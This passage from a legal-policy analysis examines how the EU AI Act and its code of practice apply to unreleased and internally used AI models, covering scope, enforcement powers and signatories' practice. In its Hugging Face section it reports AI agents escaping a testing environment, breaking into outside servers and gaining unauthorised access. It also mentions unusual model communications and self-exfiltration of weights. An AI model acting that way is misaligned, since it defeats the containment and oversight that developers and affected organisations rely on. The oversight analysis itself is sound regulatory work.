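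**A separate model used in the EU.** Suppose the company trains a second model from scratch, never plans to sell it, and lets 40 engineers in Dublin use it as a coding agent. On Pistillo's argument, the company has put a system into service in the EU and so placed the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines support the step from system to model, because they repeat the recital's rule on integration. The internal-process exception probably does not apply, either because the model has systemic risk or because the code it writes has become essential to a product. A signatory should therefore treat the model as covered. But if the Commission fined the company under the Act, the company would have a serious defence based on the definition of market placement, and a court might well accept it.

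If the Commission's view is right, a few users are enough to bring a model under the Act. Article 3(11) does not set a minimum number of users, and a model is placed on the market only once. The model could come under the Act as soon as one engineer in Dublin uses the agent for real work, and the company would then have to manage the risks from the model's use everywhere.

**A model used only abroad.** Now suppose the company cuts off the Dublin office, and only staff in California use the model, to write code and generate designs for products that the company sells in Europe. There is no own use in the EU, so the integration argument fails. Two other arguments remain:

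- *The model's output reaches the EU.* Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI system. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research agent abroad and shares the results with its European staff. But this provision mentions only systems, so it does not in itself create the duties for models in Article 55.
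- *The work is essential to a European product.* The Commission's example of essential internal processes does not specify where the processes must take place. Yet the Commission also requires readers to interpret its examples in line with the definition of market placement, which refers to the EU market.

The guidelines do cover some models supplied abroad. If a developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a system for the European market, the model also counts as placed on that market. The Commission reasons that all general-purpose models "used in the Union" should comply with the Act. In the California case, Europeans use the model's output but not the model itself. A carmaker that sells cars in Europe does not place its factory robots on the European market, and by the same logic this model probably falls outside the chapter.

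This result is hard to defend on safety grounds. A model that escapes its developer's control in California could cause the same harm in Europe as one that escapes in Dublin. A company could also move between the third and fourth cases by changing who can log in, without altering the model, its tools or its work.

### Release to selected partners

Some developers share models outside the company without releasing them to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes it as the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. About 150 organisations received it under the Project Glasswing programme, and users have since reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot.

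Limited release is much easier to classify than in-house use. The definition of "making available" covers free supply, sets no minimum number of customers and does not require a public offer. If even one partner received the model for use in the EU, Anthropic placed it on the market there. The partners were looking for real flaws in working systems, so Anthropic could not easily describe the programme as only a test of the model.

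If all the partners used the model outside the EU, it was not on the EU market by this route. A partner could still bring it to that market by building it into a product for European customers. Under the guidelines, the developer would then be the model's provider, unless it had excluded use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the partner would be.

The date on which Anthropic owed the AI Office a Model Report for Mythos Preview therefore depends on who used the model and where:

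- **Late February 2026,** if the integration argument is right and staff in the EU were among the first internal users.
- **April 2026,** if in-house use does not count but a partner in the EU received access when the programme began.
- **No date yet,** if neither staff nor partners used the model in the EU and nobody built it into a product for the EU market.

The chapter treats limited access as a way to reduce risk. One safeguard listed in Measure 5.1 is to restrict access to vetted users at first, then expand it gradually based on monitoring results. Giving vetted users access still counts as releasing the model, so the company must finish the full assessment before the first vetted customer in the EU gets access, not just before the public launch.

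Giving outside evaluators access to a model is different from placing it on the market. If it counted as market placement, no company could have them test a model before that point, as the chapter normally requires. Evaluators also work on the model itself rather than using it for their own business. But if a company let a partner both test a model and use it to secure the partner's own network, securing the network would be ordinary commercial use.

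Anthropic's next release combined both approaches. In June 2026, the company described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 passes requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

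Under the safety chapter, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Once customers in the EU can use Fable 5, the chapter also covers any version that Anthropic's staff use in-house, as well as Mythos 5, even if all Mythos 5 users are outside the EU. Anthropic could not rely on Fable 5's safeguards to show that the risks from Mythos 5 are acceptable. It would need separate reasons, such as selecting partners carefully and closely monitoring how they use the model.

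## Enforcement and signatories' practice

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to investigate how companies manage models such as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. What it can demand depends partly on whether the company has signed the code and, for an unreleased model, on whether the AI Act covers the model.

### Companies inside and outside the code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. The list does not show how many of the 21 signed the safety chapter, which is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model.

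Meta declined to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as PPC Land reports. Article 55 still applies to Meta, as it does to every provider of a systemic-risk model.

A company that has not signed the code must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it is expected to send the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply. It may also need a gap analysis (a comparison of its own measures with those in the code), independent evaluations and extensive documentation, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller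 fines.

Before release, the AI Office has fewer specific commitments to hold a company to if it has not signed the code. Suppose the company in the running example had refused to sign and had run no tests by day 45 of training. The Office could argue that Article 55 requires continuous risk assessment, but it could not point to a Framework with trigger points that the company had missed. The company also could not simply rely on the chapter's exceptions, such as the one that lifts the security commitment for models less capable than one that is free to download.

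### Dates and later changes

The rules took effect in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties began to apply to providers of new general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** providers must have brought models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission promised in its *General FAQ* to treat signatories leniently in the first year, which has now ended. If a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment then, the AI Office would consider it to be acting in good faith and would not say it had broken the code.

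Under the Commission's same-model rule, a company that released a model in June 2025 and fine-tuned a new version from the same run in December 2026 could claim the 2027 deadline for the new version. A model from a separate run gets no extra time, even if the company never releases it, because it was not on the market before August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed none of these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the Commission's powers over models unchanged. The code has not changed either, and the Commission still publishes the July 2025 text.

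### Powers over models

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow the Commission to request information, evaluate models and require measures, and Article 101 sets the fines. All four provisions refer to "providers" and to general-purpose AI models, so the disputes about scope also arise under each of them.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance | Likely, if the company already sells another model in the EU |
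| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test the model, with access to source code if appropriate | Only if the Act covers the unreleased model |
| Require safeguards (Article 93) | Request measures to reduce a systemic risk | Only if the Act covers it, and only after an evaluation |
| Restrict the market (Article 93) | Limit sales, or have the model withdrawn or recalled | Could block an EU release, but not training |
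| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed, except for failing to answer a valid request |

The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 is the easiest to use before release. Most leading developers already sell a model in Europe, so they are providers, and the Commission can ask for any information it needs to assess whether they comply. On day 45, it could ask the company in the example whether its new model shares a pre-training run with a product, who can use the new model, and whether that model could access the weights of the models on sale. The company might refuse questions that concerned only the new model, but the Commission could reply that it needs the answers to work out whether the Act applies. A company with no model on the EU market would have a much better case for refusing.

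**Evaluations.** The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That fits the Commission's view that duties begin with pre-training. But Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, and a company could refuse access by arguing that its model is still in research and outside the Act.

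**Required measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The article does not mention Article 55 in the same way. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found grounds for "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore needs access to the model. If it reached such a finding on day 45, it could ask for tighter limits on in-house use. It might argue that a pause in training would also reduce the risk, but the article mentions only restrictions on the market.

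The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to take a required measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

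### Whether breaking the code is punishable

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, but the code is not part of the Act. The Commission therefore cannot fine a signatory merely for skipping a lighter test that it promised in its Framework. It would have to show that, without the test, the signatory failed to assess systemic risk as Article 55 requires. The skipped test would be useful evidence, since the signatory itself had declared the test appropriate.

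The code also affects the size of a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must take account of commitments a provider has made in a code of practice. A company that followed most of the chapter could ask for a lower fine, but one that signed and then ignored it would be unlikely to get much of a reduction.

The Commission can make a voluntary statement enforceable in two ways. A company that gives a false account of its tests in a Framework breaks the code, but Article 101 refers to misleading *answers to requests*, so the Commission can ask the same questions formally under Article 91. It can also accept a provider's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that offer binding by decision. Breaking a promise to restrict in-house use of a dangerous model could then carry a legal penalty, which it would not if the promise were only in a Framework.

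### Inspections of in-house AI systems

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI *systems* built on a company's own model. The Office alone now supervises most of these systems, including when the provider or another part of the same business uses them. An in-house coding agent counts as one of these systems if the company has put it into service in the EU.

Under the new Article 75a, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to give access to its AI systems and keep relevant data. An order to keep data would be particularly useful for investigating in-house agents, because companies overwrite logs and early versions of models. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company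 with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

These powers exist to enforce the rules for systems, which impose few duties on an ordinary coding agent. The AI Office therefore needs a reason connected with those rules before it sends inspectors to Dublin. It may use the information it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation". Because the regulation includes Article 55, evidence from a justified inspection of an agent could arguably support a case about the model inside it. The company would object if officials had used the inspection to get around the conditions in Articles 91 and 92. The right of entry applies only within the EU, so it does not cover engineers and servers in California.

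### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, put the number at over 30. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

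Each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer must be truthful. Article 91 has no separate category for simple requests, and a provider must supply what the Commission asks for.

The subjects of the requests are relevant to unreleased models. In October, Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Companies need such environments mainly for testing, often before the model has any customers.

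According to Mätzler, the AI Office also has tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations. On 9 October, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The panel's 60 members include Samwald and Bengio, who chaired working groups on the code.

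The Office has limited staff. Agence Europe reported that, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Digital Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the Office but sets no figure. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading companies. That would let officials see work before release, but it would require many more officials.

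### The Hugging Face case

The first test of the Act's reach concerns models that companies were still evaluating. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report attributes the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model used only inside the company. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

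The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed the requests without naming the companies.

The requests themselves are on firm ground, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU. A finding that either company breached Article 55 would be harder to defend. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that the research exemption puts testing out of reach, and Article 2(8) does expressly exclude "testing" before market placement. The Commission has at least three possible answers:

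- *The model is a version of a product.* If either of OpenAI's models came from the same pre-training run as one on the EU market, the Commission would treat it as the same model, and the exclusion would have ended when the product went on sale.
- *The model was already in use.* If OpenAI's staff in the EU also used the research model for real work, the Commission could rely on the integration argument.
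- *The test took place in the real world.* Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and the agent reached a real company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape does not fit that definition.

The first answer is the strongest, and it depends on a fact the AI Office can ask for. If the research model came from a separate training run and nobody in the EU used it, the Commission would probably have to argue that the duties begin during training, whatever happens later. A court could well reject that argument.

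Timing is another difficulty. The break-in happened shortly before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, in the year when it had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith. The duties already applied, but a fine for conduct in July would be open to challenge. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission showed that weak containment had continued after 2 August.

Commentators also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's reading of the reporting duty clearly covers a model that steals its own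 weights, but less clearly covers one that breaks into somebody else's computers.

A later case shows the effect of this uncertainty. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. If the reporting threshold stays unclear, the Office's knowledge of models in testing will continue to depend on what companies choose to tell it.

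### How three signatories approach unreleased models

Signatories need not publish their full Frameworks, so outsiders must judge them largely by the policies they choose to publish and by what they do. Martino Lena adds that even the AI Office will find signatories hard to compare, because each partly defines what counts as safe, as conclusive evidence and as enough testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. Signatories would have to disclose their choices but would still be free to make them.

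| Signatory | Policy | Practice before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 | Staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement |
| OpenAI | Explained in July 2026 how its safety work follows the code | Ran a research model that only its own staff could use |
| Google | Recommends security level SL4 for models that can automate machine-learning research, but wants the whole field to adopt it | Uses its agent AlphaEvolve to make the training of Gemini models more efficient |

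OpenAI published its account days before enforcement began. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes it as covering safety, security and transparency. The AI Office may learn more from OpenAI's conduct during training. According to Huxiu, security experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications by the model during tests in May and had let training continue, which left the problem in the model's weights. If the safety chapter covered that model, such communications should have led to a closer assessment under Measure 1.2. On the broader reading of Measure 4.2, OpenAI also needed to decide whether the risks were still acceptable before it trained the model further.

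Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause bears on the same question. A company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that carry on, and Google's condition on SL4 reflects a similar concern. But Anthropic's promise under the code is separate from its own policy and did not lapse in February. As a signatory, Anthropic may still proceed with a covered model only if the risks are acceptable, whatever its competitors do.

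Anthropic has some room in how it defines "acceptable", because signatories write their own criteria. A company could try to treat a risk as acceptable because a rival's model already creates it. The AI Office could object that, under the chapter, tiers should be based mainly on what the company's own model can do, and that a second dangerous model adds to the danger from the first.
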